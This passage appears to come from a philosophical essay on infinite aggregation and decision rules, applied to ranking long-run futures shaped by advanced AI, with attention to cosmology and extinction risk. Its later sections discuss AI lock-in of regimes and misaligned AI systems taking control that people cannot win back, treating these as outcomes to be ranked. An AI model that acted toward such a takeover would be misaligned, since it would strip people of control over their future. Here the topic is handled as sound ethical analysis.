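| Different norms, (2, 6, …) made more likely | −0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, … | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, … |

The choice of norms is the easiest. The long-run average of (2, 6, 2, 6, …) is 4 and that of the alternative is 3.5, so both rules favour making the first sequence more likely.

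This verdict assumes that the numbers already measure value. Suppose instead that they measure welfare, and that someone who gives priority to the worse off values each life at the logarithm of its welfare. Since 2 × 6 equals 3 × 4, the two streams have equal totals after every even period. After every odd period, the total for the more equal norms is about 0.41 higher. Catching-up therefore ranks those norms higher, while strict overtaking ranks neither above the other.

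The ranking in the mixed case depends on which kind of life comes first. With one life per period, the case is a scaled-down version of the alternating pair, so catching-up favours making the population more likely if a good life comes first and less likely if a bad one does, while strict overtaking gives no ranking in either version. But if the first period holds one good life and every later period holds one bad life and one good one, the running difference stays at 0.01, and both rules favour making the population more likely. Limit-discounting also depends on the order. With one life per period, it values the population at 1/2 if a good life comes first and −1/2 if a bad one does. It is hard to believe that the value of creating an endless population could depend on which kind of life comes first.

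When the options differ in who will exist, the running difference between the two populations is 1, 0, −1, 0, repeated forever, as in the 1,0,0,1 pair. The 50 per cent chance of existence halves this difference, but it still switches between positive and negative, so overtaking and catching-up leave these options unranked too.

Relativity also makes it difficult to rely on time order. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* points out that how remote in time an event is depends on the frame of reference, and counts this as a further serious problem for theories that add up value. A civilisation spread widely through space may have no single order of periods in which to add up value.

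### Better in every period, worse in every outcome

Frank Arntzenius, Bostrom and Christopher Meacham have each proposed a version of taking expected values location by location. Wilkinson objects with a case called Egregious Energy, in which a new fuel brings a temporary boom, followed by pollution that harms everyone who lives later, but by less and less over time. The longer the technology takes to start working, the longer the boom lasts. The table gives the value in each period relative to not using the fuel.

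| Outcome | Probability | Period 1 | Periods 2–3 | Periods 4–7 | Periods 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected value | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

Using the fuel is certain to turn out infinitely worse than leaving it alone, because in every possible outcome each block of periods after the boom brings a total harm of 1, and there are infinitely many blocks. Yet using the fuel looks better by expected value, which is positive in every period and adds up to 2 over all periods.

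The two answers come from adding the same terms in different orders. The total is 2 if we combine the outcomes first, one period at a time, and minus infinity if we combine the periods first, one outcome at a time. The Sum of Value-Probability Differences leaves the pair unranked because these totals differ. Overtaking, applied to expected values, ranks the fuel higher.

Two principles conflict in this case. Under ex ante Pareto, a prospect becomes better if its expected value rises at every location. Under statewise dominance, one prospect is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. Expected total value satisfies both principles in finite worlds, but here Wilkinson keeps statewise dominance and gives up ex ante Pareto, arguing that a theory of choice should help us get better outcomes.

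Wilkinson's other argument seems stronger. In outcome 1, the values of the first seven periods add up to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so replacing them all with zeros leaves the outcome exactly as good. We can also use the boom in every other outcome to cancel the harm that follows it. No period then has a positive value in any outcome, so each period's expected value is zero or negative, and the location-by-location method now rejects the fuel. But each outcome is as good as before, so if the value of a gamble depends on how good its outcomes are, the result should not have changed.

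Hong and Russell (2024) show in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that the conflict does not depend on adding up infinite amounts of value. In their example, the guests in an endless hotel belong to a red team or a blue team. Each team is divided into cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power n² people in the nth. The host tosses a coin until it lands heads. In the game One Team Wins, a separate toss picks a team, and if the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in that team's nth cohort gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if heads comes on the first toss. If the first heads comes on toss n + 1, everyone in both teams' nth cohorts gets a cake.

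| First heads on toss | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Someone in the nth cohort has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of getting a cake in either game, so the games are equally good for every guest. But One Team Wins gives out more cakes whatever happens.

Hong and Russell generalise the example into a theorem. Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance conflict if two weak assumptions hold. The first is that a loss to finitely many people can be made up for by a large enough gain to finitely many others. The second is that, for any one person, a chance of something good can be made up for by an equal or greater chance of something good enough.

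Rejecting either assumption has serious drawbacks. If we reject the first, we must treat some people as mattering less than others, or accept almost no trade-offs between people. Views that reject the second can imply that a small chance of one cake is better than twice that chance of a hundred cakes. Giving up ex ante Pareto is also a problem, because lowering everyone's risk of harm can then make things worse overall.

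Ex ante Pareto is probably the easiest principle to give up when ranking streams. It is attractive when locations are people, because each person has an interest in good prospects. But periods have no interests, so it is less clear why a period's prospects should matter apart from how the whole future turns out.

The conflict also arises only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. If there are finitely many, and one prospect overtakes another in each of them, then from some period on it leads in all of them at once, so its expected running total leads too. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* assumes a version of both principles, without contradiction, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

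Even with infinitely many outcomes, the conflict cannot reverse a difference in expected long-run averages if the values are bounded and every outcome has a long-run average. A prospect that is better in every outcome has at least as high an average in each one, so its expected average is at least as high too. In Egregious Energy, all the averages are zero because the harm grows by only 1 per block while the blocks keep doubling in length.

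Wilkinson offers a method that respects statewise dominance by comparing the sizes of the steps between outcomes. For example, suppose one option gives (1, 0, 1, 0, …) for certain and the other is a coin toss between (3, 3, 3, …) and (0, 0, 0, …). The lower step, from the worst outcome to the middle one, is (1, 0, 1, 0, …). The upper step, from the middle outcome to the best, is (2, 3, 2, 3, …). By Pareto, the upper step is better than (2, 0, 2, 0, …), so it is more than twice the lower step. Compared with the certain option, the toss has an equal chance of losing the lower step or gaining the upper one, so the toss is better. This method needs only a bound on the relative sizes of the steps, so it works even when the outcomes have no total value.

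Suppose we replace the toss with a gamble that has a 49.9 per cent chance of (2, 2, 2, …) and otherwise gives all zeros. The odd locations then lose 0.002 in expectation and the even ones gain 0.998. The Sum of Differences cannot rank this pair because it cannot compare the steps closely enough. But Wilkinson's method works with almost any ranking of outcomes, and when combined with overtaking it favours the gamble whenever the chance of (2, 2, 2, …) is above 25 per cent.

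### Why infinite stakes swamp finite ones

Once a rule ranks an infinite gain as an improvement, no finite loss outweighs it. Overtaking ranks any permanent gain per period above any finite loss. A small chance of such a gain has the same effect, because in expectation it is a smaller permanent gain. If an action reduces value by a billion units now and raises by one in a trillion the chance of a future that is better by 1 unit in every period forever, its expected running total catches up with that of not acting after 10²¹ periods and stays ahead from then on.

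Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this consequence. They think any theory in the spirit of risk-neutral total value, which ranks gambles by their expected totals, should give infinite improvements absolute priority over finite ones. They add that this priority strengthens longtermism, the view that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future, because nearly all chances of an infinite effect lie there.

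The theory implies that a tiny increase in the chance of an infinite good would justify the certain destruction of a million human species, if nothing else offset it. Bostrom called this the fanaticism problem. Most people would take it as a sign that the theory is flawed.

It is difficult to avoid the conclusion that a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite payoff is better than a modest benefit for certain. We could start with the modest benefit and repeatedly cut its probability by 1 per cent of its current level, each time raising the payoff enough to make up for the cut. After about 2,750 steps, the probability is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the modest benefit, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. To reject the conclusion, we have to hold either that at some step no finite payoff could make up for so small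 a cut, or that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement.

A popular response is to ignore very small probabilities. Hong and Russell test it with a fair lottery that has a million tickets, each held by a different person, and a cake as the prize. If a chance of one in a million is small enough to ignore, the lottery is no better than nothing for any ticket-holder, so by ex ante Pareto it is no better than nothing overall, even though somebody is certain to win a cake. Anyone who has given up ex ante Pareto because of Egregious Energy can escape this argument, but they still have to say how finely to divide the possibilities, because every future is extremely improbable if we describe it in enough detail.

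*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a less demanding theory of choice based on stochastic dominance. Roughly, one prospect is better than another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of turning out at least that well, and for some outcome it has a higher chance. The paper argues that this theory recovers much of expected value reasoning and may avoid fanaticism, and that endless worlds may be easier to rank if the theory of choice does not need cardinal values. However, Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives counterexamples to the usual form of the principle when outcomes are infinite or incomparable, so the principle needs repair before it can help compare gambles over endless futures.

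Other ways to avoid the conclusion include discounting later welfare, giving extra weight to people close to us, and counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson judge that each of these has worse drawbacks than extending risk-neutral total value to infinite worlds. They are less confident that the extension will rank enough real choices. Actions that affect the long run may improve the prospects of infinitely many locations and worsen those of infinitely many others. They think we would plausibly have good reason to give up the theory if the options in most such choices turned out to be incomparable.

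Time order makes this less likely in some cases. It also lets finite benefits count again. When the choice determines who will exist, a one-off bonus can decide between the options, as it did in the 1,0,0,1 pair. Here, a guaranteed benefit of more than 0.5 to people alive today is enough under both overtaking and catching-up. Under the Sum of Value-Probability Differences, no finite benefit could decide between the options, because the gains and losses would both still be infinite.

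## Whether actual AI futures are affected

The gaps in the overtaking rule affect a choice about AI only if three conditions hold. First, the choice must predictably change value in infinitely many periods, meaning that it changes the probabilities we should assign given our evidence, and not merely what will happen. Second, the running difference in expected value between the options must keep changing sign, by amounts that do not shrink to zero. Third, it must be the case that no other rule we can accept settles the comparison.

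### How long the universe lasts

Under ordinary physics, the predictable effects of our choices seem to be finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that heat death, when the universe runs out of usable energy, should end life as we know it after a finite time. Nothing travels faster than light, so our descendants can reach only a finite amount of space before then.

How long the universe lasts depends on dark energy, which makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy and speeds up its expansion. In the standard model, the density of dark energy stays constant and space expands forever at an accelerating rate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this fate a big freeze.

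In 2025, a survey of 14 million galaxies cast some doubt on the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy is constant. Combined with data from supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the survey results differed from a constant density by 4.2 standard deviations. Physicists usually want 5 before they announce a discovery. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better supernova measurements have since cut the figure to between 3.2 and 3.4. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, got 3.3 from the largest supernova sample so far, but their Bayesian comparison favoured changing dark energy only weakly. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, got 3.0, and between 2.3 and 3.2 when they left out one kind of data at a time. Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 standard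 deviations into odds of about 5 to 1 for changing dark energy, and judge the case "Not Proven".

The universe has no end date whether dark energy is constant or changing. If it is constant, distant galaxies eventually disappear from view. If it changes as the data tentatively suggest, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the expansion slows but never stops. Lahav and Shah say that a recollapse would need something more, such as a negative cosmological constant, and that the data do not favour this.

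Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) disagree in *The Lifespan of our Universe*. They model dark energy as a very light particle field plus a cosmological constant, and their best fit makes the constant negative. In that case, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now, after a total life of 33 billion years. But they relied on the older figure of 4.2 and acknowledge that a wide range of values fits the data. In their model, the sign of the constant determines whether the universe collapses, and *Quintessential α-attractors, updated* (2026) finds that in some related models even a tiny negative constant leads to collapse. Measurements may never rule out a value slightly below zero, so collapse deserves some probability, though a small one on present evidence.

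### Whether life could last as long

Life might not last forever even in an endless universe. Dyson's idea of hibernating for longer and longer stretches, mentioned earlier, is meant to allow unlimited thought on a finite supply of energy. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* explains that a creature thinks at a rate proportional to its temperature but uses energy at a rate proportional to the square of its temperature. If the temperature falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the thoughts add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, while the energy adds up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65. The creature must also get rid of waste heat quickly enough, and hibernation solves this problem because the creature can keep radiating heat while its metabolism is stopped.

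This scheme works only if the expansion of the universe slows down. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that constant dark energy sets a minimum temperature, and that life would need refrigerators, which themselves use energy, to get any colder. Each thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many thoughts.

The dark energy results may matter more for whether life can continue forever than for how the universe ends. In the models in *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), the universe's expansion stops accelerating between 27 and 92 billion years from now. It then continues forever at a slowing rate, and no horizon permanently cuts off distant regions. These dates are extrapolated from fitted curves, and their error bars are unknown. Still, if dark energy is weakening, the main physical objection to Dyson's scheme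 for endless life no longer applies.

Krauss and Starkman think endless life would fail anyway. They argue that a civilisation can recover only finite energy in any universe that expands forever. Gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region, and a machine that lived off background radiation could collect infinite energy only if it started with roughly ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe. Hibernation needs alarm clocks, all of which eventually break. Computers that waste almost no energy don't help either, in their view, because a mind with finite memory must keep erasing old memories, which gives off heat. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's reply that endless life is still possible if analog computers replace digital ones. The dispute seems unsettled, but endless life needs many more things to go right than a finite future does.

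Tarsney and Wilkinson list some other routes to endless effects:

- **New universes.** In Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, events in one universe affect others, and our descendants might deliberately create new ones.
- **Unlimited computation.** A future civilisation might perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds before heat death.
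- **Random fluctuations.** In some versions of the standard model, particles go on colliding after heat death and very occasionally form a brain, a civilisation or even a galaxy.

They find random fluctuations the closest of these to established physics. Slight changes in gravity or electric fields could alter which brains form, so our actions may well have endless effects through them. But nobody can tell whether a particular choice makes a particular brain more or less likely, so the probabilities are the same whatever we choose and cancel out when we compare choices. Some physicists would also reject any model that implies these brains.

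New universes and unlimited computation are more speculative, but they do not cancel out. Anything that raises the chance of human survival also raises the chance that someone eventually uses such technology. The values that AI systems help to entrench could determine whether a civilisation with this power uses it, and for what.

On some theories of rational choice, our choices may have endless effects even without exotic technology. In an infinitely large universe, infinitely many people face situations almost exactly like ours. Under evidential decision theory, we should treat our choice as evidence about theirs. If we decide to test an AI system properly, we should expect most of them to do so too, so the expected benefits are infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that even a small credence in such a theory might be enough.

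A small probability of endless predictable effects remains. It still matters for anyone who lets infinite stakes outweigh finite ones, as Tarsney and Wilkinson do. Those who ignore very small probabilities can probably rank AI futures by ordinary expected totals.

### When the end date is uncertain

Extinction risk can also make the comparison finite. If civilisation has the same chance p of ending each year, its expected duration is 1/p years. The chance of surviving to a given year shrinks by a constant factor each year, which reduces the expected value of later years as discounting does. The expected difference between any two streams with bounded values is therefore finite.

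A choice that loses 1,000 units once, now, and gains 0.1 units a year for as long as civilisation lasts recovers its loss after 10,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of p, the expected total gain is 0.1/p, which equals the loss when the risk is 1 in 10,000. The expected gain is only 100 units at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 units at 1 in a million. The chance that somebody reverses the gain lowers the expected total in the same way. If extinction risk is negligible but the chance of reversal is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected gain is again about 100 units.

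Using the average risk gives the wrong answer here because the long futures come almost entirely from the possibility that the risk is low. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which would make the gain worth only about 200. But the gain is worth 100 at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower one, so its expected value is 5,050, which easily justifies the loss.

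Without a lower limit on the risk, the expected duration can be infinite. The next table compares a known risk of 0.5 per cent a year with one that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 per cent.

| | Risk known to be 0.5% | Risk unknown, from 0 to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 100 years | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 0.0067 | 0.10 |
| Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 0.010 |
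| Expected duration | 200 years | Infinite |

When the risk is unknown, the chance of surviving t years eventually falls only as 100/t. The sum of 1/t over all years is infinite, so civilisation's expected lifespan is infinite even though it is still certain to end. The chance declines slowly because survival is evidence of safety. Someone who watched civilisation last 1,000 years should lower their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

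If the risk falls over time, civilisation may never end. A yearly risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century leaves an 82 per cent chance of surviving forever. But if the risk always stays above some level greater than zero, the expected duration is finite. For example, if physics guarantees a risk of at least one in a billion each year, the expected duration is at most a billion years. The answer therefore depends on how much probability we give to risks very close to zero, and we have hardly any evidence about that.

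These distinctions determine which gaps in the ranking remain. If values are bounded and the expected duration is finite, there are none. If the expected duration is infinite but civilisation is certain to end, swings of limited size fade out because later periods count for less and less. The earlier pair that repeats (1, 0, 0, 1) against (0, 1, 1, 0) can then be ranked.

Catching-up still cannot rank the two streams that trade places in blocks of doubling length. With the unknown risk from the table and one period per year, their expected running difference ends up swinging between about −34 and 35 forever. A guaranteed benefit of 36 units today would now decide the comparison in favour of whichever stream received it, whereas no finite benefit could do so without extinction risk.

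Knowing the risk is enough to rank this pair, because the risk acts as a discount rate. But the ranking reverses each time that rate halves, as the earlier figures showed, so anyone who can't estimate the risk to within a factor of two can't say which stream is better.

### Lock-in, cycles and contests

Even when a choice has endless effects, its outcomes can be ranked if the difference between their running totals eventually stays on one side of zero. Lock-in can produce such a difference. If AI makes one set of institutions permanent at a value of 4 a year, and the alternative is permanent at 3, every rule based on running totals ranks the first higher.

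AI could plausibly make a lock-in last. Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, heirs quarrelled or soldiers refused to fire. A digital ruler need not age, and its operators can copy its values exactly, store the copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every earlier ruler needed. If one authority controlled all advanced AI, there might be nobody left able to overthrow it.

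But exact copying preserves only a description of the values, which doesn't settle how they apply to situations nobody imagined when it was written. Copies with different experiences may also come to disagree. A system may drift if it keeps learning, but it may be unable to handle new threats if it stops. Control over AI may also stay divided between rivals. Even if a regime is very stable on a human timescale, that is weak evidence that it will last forever. A regime with a one in a million chance of falling each year has a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million.

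The expansion of the universe would break up a universal regime but protect each regional one from distant rivals. Krauss and Starkman calculate that, if dark energy is constant, light from outside our local group of galaxy clusters will be stretched more than 5,000-fold in roughly 150 billion years, and by the same factor again every 150 billion years after that. No government could enforce anything or invade a rival across such a gap.

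A lock-in may also make permanent a rule that produces good and bad periods in turn, rather than a steady stream of value. For example, a constitution could make two factions with opposed values alternate in power forever. If the alternation repeats, even a small difference in long-run averages is enough to rank two such futures, and we should expect the averages to differ unless something makes them exactly equal.

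The most likely source of exact equality is a choice that changes only the timing of a cycle. Suppose good centuries, worth 1 unit a year, alternate forever with bad centuries, worth 0. Under one policy, the world starts halfway through a good century, and under the other it starts halfway through a bad one. The running difference in total value rises to 50, falls to −50 and returns to zero in every cycle. Overtaking and catching-up leave the two policies unranked, but they would favor a policy that also brought a one-off benefit of more than 50 units.

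Finite memory may rule out anything worse than this. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of information, which would allow it only finitely many distinct computations. For ages to keep doubling in length, something must count the years, and counting to T takes about log₂ T bits of memory. A locked-in civilisation with bounded memory will therefore eventually lose count. If it follows fixed rules in a stable environment, it resembles the finite decision processes that Jonsson studied, in which limit-discounting ranks every pair. The argument is not conclusive, because an outside clock, such as the falling temperature of a universe that keeps expanding, could do the counting instead.

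Unpredictability can help the overtaking rule rank futures with contests for power, which look like a harder case for it. Suppose a good regime is worth 1 unit a year and a bad one 0, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that power changes hands. In any actual history, the lead between the two futures may keep changing forever. The expected advantage of starting under the good regime, however, is 1 unit in the first year, 0.98 in the second, 0.9604 in the third and so on, shrinking as the starting point matters less. These advantages add up to 50 units, so starting under the good regime is better in expectation.

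If the regime in power also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entrenching itself forever, starting under the good regime raises the chance that the good regime ends up permanently in power by nearly 5 percentage points. This is a lasting gain in the expected average, so no finite loss outweighs it under the overtaking rule.

So in expected value, the running difference keeps changing sign only if we can predict today when the good and bad ages will come under each option, for the endless future. Hardly anyone could claim to know that about AI. There are still cases where the timing doesn't matter, such as the earlier gambles over who will exist, if we compare people instead of periods.

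### Chaos in an infinite world

Wilkinson has identified a way for unpredictable effects to bring the gaps back. *Chaos, add infinitum* starts from two problems. The universe is chaotic, so our actions have long-lasting effects that we can't foresee, and we typically can't say which of two actions will turn out better. The universe is also probably infinite, so we can't compare outcomes by their totals. Each problem has a solution on its own. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has proposed one for chaos, and theories of infinite aggregation deal with infinite value. Wilkinson argues that these solutions fail when the problems occur together, because infinite outcomes that differ by chaotic effects are incomparable.

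A random walk shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy on AI brings a certain benefit of a million units now. It also changes the course of history, so that each later year is equally likely to be 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than it would have been. After t years, these yearly differences typically add up to about √t units in either direction, so they take about a trillion years to rival the initial benefit. If the universe collapsed in 20 billion years, they would typically add up to only about 141,000 units, and the policy would almost certainly turn out better. In an endless future, the total difference, including the initial benefit, crosses zero again and again with probability 1, so the overtaking rule cannot rank the outcome with the policy against the outcome without it.

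The yearly effects cancel in expected value, though, and the expected running difference is a million in every year. The overtaking and catching-up criteria therefore both rank the policy higher. Tarsney and Wilkinson's Sum of Value-Probability Differences also ranks it higher, because the policy leaves the chances in later years unchanged.

The main question is whether one prospect can be better than another when its outcome is certain not to be better. Someone might think it can't, because any reason to prefer a prospect must come from the outcomes it might lead to. On behalf of the expected-value view, I would reply that we can match the outcomes differently. For each future that could follow without the policy, an equally likely future with the policy is the same except for the extra million.

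When the cases are matched in this way, the policy is better in every one. This seems a good reason to choose it, although Wilkinson warns that any solution to the problem has some peculiar implications for how value adds up.

If random fluctuations continue after heat death and our actions disturb them, then every choice, even what to eat for breakfast, has endless chaotic effects. Chaos therefore gives no special reason to doubt comparisons between AI policies. It raises the same problem for every comparison, and matching equally likely futures works equally well as a response in each case.

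That answer requires the unforeseen effects to be evenly balanced. Tarsney and Wilkinson stress that the key condition is that opposite long-term effects are equally probable. They plausibly are when we choose breakfast. But we may have definite reasons to expect a treaty that slows AI development to do both lasting good, such as reducing accidents, and lasting harm, such as giving a less careful rival the lead. Those reasons do not cancel by symmetry, so we have to estimate the two probabilities. If we cannot, the difficulty comes from our ignorance and would be much the same in a finite world.

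### Whether another rule can settle what is left

Limit-discounting settles most of the remaining cases that repeat. It ranks the two policies that differ only in the timing of good and bad centuries as equally good, so any benefit to people alive today, however small, breaks the tie. The rule is easy to accept here, since few people would insist that the point at which an eternal cycle starts matters in itself.

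Neither this rule nor Ord's method ranks ages that keep doubling in length. We would face such a choice only if life never ended, a clock never lost count, and we knew how today's policy sets the schedule. Each condition is doubtful, and all three together are very improbable.

It matters much more whether value should be attached to periods of time. Limit-discounting and the expected running difference both need an order in which to add up value. If someone attaches value to people instead and refuses to order them, the earlier gambles over who will exist stay unranked. This requires only a small chance of an endless population and a policy that affects who will belong to it, not a cycle or a clock, so almost any major decision about AI would meet the conditions.

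## How catastrophic outcomes rank

Six long-run outcomes cover most of what people hope for or fear from advanced AI. The table models each one as a stream of illustrative yearly values for the whole world, where an empty year counts as zero.

| Outcome | Stream | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady flourishing | 10 every year | 10 |
| Recoverable setback | −8 for 1,000 years, then 10 every year | 10 |
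| Permanent mediocre rule | 2 every year | 2 |
| Extinction | 10 for 1,000 years, then 0 every year | 0 |
| Permanent misery | −8 every year | −8 |
| Endless swing | Good ages at 10 and bad ages at −8, in turn | Depends on how long the ages last |

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what civilisation could have become. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) mentions two that leave people alive: a global totalitarian regime that never falls, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that takes control and conserves human beings much as we conserve giant pandas. The term can therefore cover mediocre rule, extinction and misery, although these rank very differently.

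A future can also be mediocre without a tyrant. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects that if civilisation survives this century, its future will be worth less than a tenth of the best it could feasibly achieve.

### The first five in order

Flourishing and the setback have the same long-run average, so their averages cannot rank them. Flourishing's cumulative lead grows by 18 a year for 1,000 years and then stays at 18,000, which makes it better by exactly that amount. The other three comparisons follow from the earlier result that a lasting gap in average value outweighs any finite head start. By year 1,000, the future with the setback is 10,000 behind mediocre rule, but it then gains 8 a year and catches up in year 2,250. Mediocre rule overtakes extinction after year 5,000, while misery never catches up with extinction.

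| Step | What decides it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing above setback | A loss of 18,000 that nothing repays | Recovery restores the old level and goes no higher |
| Setback above mediocre rule | Averages of 10 and 2 | Recovery is complete enough, and later gains can make up for earlier misery |
| Mediocre rule above extinction | Averages of 2 and 0 | A year of mediocre rule is worth more than an empty one |
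| Extinction above misery | Averages of 0 and −8 | A year of misery is worth less than an empty one, and the misery never ends |

If the survivors learned enough from the setback to live at 10.01 from then on, the first step would be reversed, though they would need about 1.8 million years to make up the loss.

Recovery can also be disputed on factual grounds. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. This fits the table if the survivors' descendants rebuild, because the loss from the partial catastrophe is then finite, while the loss from extinction is infinite. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, accept Parfit's ethics but dispute the demographic assumption. If the survivors have just enough children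 to replace themselves, the population stays at a hundredth of its former size. If value is also proportional to population, each later year is worth 0.1 instead of 10. The partial catastrophe then loses 9.9 a year compared with peace, and extinction loses only 0.1 a year more. A setback of this kind would rank below mediocre rule.

A year without humans may still contain good or bad lives, because other animals may survive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals, and some people think most wild animals have lives not worth living. But in one or two billion years the brightening sun will boil away the seas and end those lives too. The animals therefore add only a finite amount, positive or negative, to the extinction stream,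 and cannot change the last two steps.

### Placing the endless swing

If good and bad ages last equally long, the future that swings between them has an average value of 1 and ranks between mediocre rule and extinction. It ranks above mediocre rule if good ages take up more than five ninths of the time, and below extinction if they take up less than four ninths.

When exactly four ninths of the years in a swing between good and bad ages are good, its ranking against extinction depends on when extinction happens. Suppose good ages of 400 years alternate with bad ages of 500. In each cycle, the swing's running total climbs to 4,000 and returns to zero. Extinction after 1,000 good years has a total of 10,000, so it is better than the swing. Extinction after 200 good years has a total of 2,000. The swing's total keeps rising above and falling below that level, so neither outcome is better.

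When the ages grow longer, the answer depends on how fast they grow.

| Length of each age | Average value up to year t | Place of the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | Approaches 1 | Between mediocre rule and extinction |
| One year longer than the last | Approaches 1 | Between mediocre rule and extinction |
| Twice as long as the last | Keeps moving between about −2 and 4 | Below flourishing and above misery, but unranked against mediocre rule and extinction |
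| Ten times as long as the last | Keeps moving between about −6.4 and 8.4 | The same |

More generally, suppose each age is k times as long as the one before. The swing is better than extinction if its bad ages are less than 1/k times as bad as its good ages are good, and worse if they are more than k times as bad. Strictly between those limits, the two are unranked. For example, if each age is twice as long as the last and good years are worth 10, the two are unranked when bad years are worth between −5 and −20.

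Giving suffering extra weight can close that gap. MacAskill estimates, in unfinished work, that someone unsure which moral view is right should count bads such as suffering four to ten times as heavily as goods such as happiness. At a weight of four, a bad year in the swing counts as −32 instead of −8. The swing with equal ages then averages −11, and the one with doubling ages never averages more than about −4 in the long run. Both rank below extinction but above permanent misery, which averages −32.

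Other rules rank the swing even lower. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) proposes a criterion for comparing futures that contain different people. It ignores who people are and when they live, and considers them in order, starting with the worst off. If the numbers stand for individual welfare, the swing contains infinitely many people at −8, so the criterion never reaches anyone from a good age, and the swing ties with permanent misery. Few people would accept that the good half of an endless history counts for nothing because the other half is bad.

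### AI takeover is several outcomes

AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back, has no row in the table of outcomes because its rank depends on whether humans survive, whether the systems have welfare, and what the systems build.

| | Systems have no welfare | Systems have good lives | Systems have miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out | Extinction | Up to flourishing, or beyond it | Permanent misery |
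| Humans survive under AI control | Usually mediocre rule, or misery if the systems treat them badly | From mediocre rule to flourishing, or beyond it | Misery, if the systems greatly outnumber humans |

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most other extinction risks would destroy civilisation, whereas AI systems that took over and killed or disempowered us could still build a civilisation across many galaxies. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

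If only welfare matters, a civilisation of that kind has no value of its own unless somebody in it has welfare. Many philosophers think welfare requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but Mogensen notes that others think consciousness without such feelings is enough, or preferences without consciousness. Two people could therefore agree about everything the systems do and still disagree about whether a takeover amounts to extinction.

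The systems might also create other minds. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites an estimate that computers across the galaxy could support 10⁴⁵ digital people per century. In a population that large, the fate of surviving humans would hardly affect the total. Mogensen adds that digital minds might have lives far better or far worse than any animal's, because easy, reliable copying and designs that biology can't produce allow a wider range of minds.

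Before it happens, a takeover could lead to any of several streams. Suppose it leaves no human beings, with a 70 per cent chance that the systems have no welfare, a 20 per cent chance of a good civilisation worth 6 a year, and a 10 per cent chance of permanent misery at −8. The expected average is 0.4, slightly better than extinction. Moving only 5 percentage points from the good civilisation to misery lowers it to −0.3, slightly worse than extinction. Nobody has evidence precise enough to settle probabilities like these, so it makes little sense to give takeover one fixed place in the ranking.

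Some people would object to the whole calculation. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the fitting response is to sustain it. On that view, happy machines do not replace what a takeover destroys. But it is hard to say which successors would count as part of humanity. Many of us would not consider it extinction if our descendants were minds copied from human brains onto computers, with much the same psychology. Mogensen suggests that what matters may be whether our descendants became different from us for good reasons.

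### What survival adds

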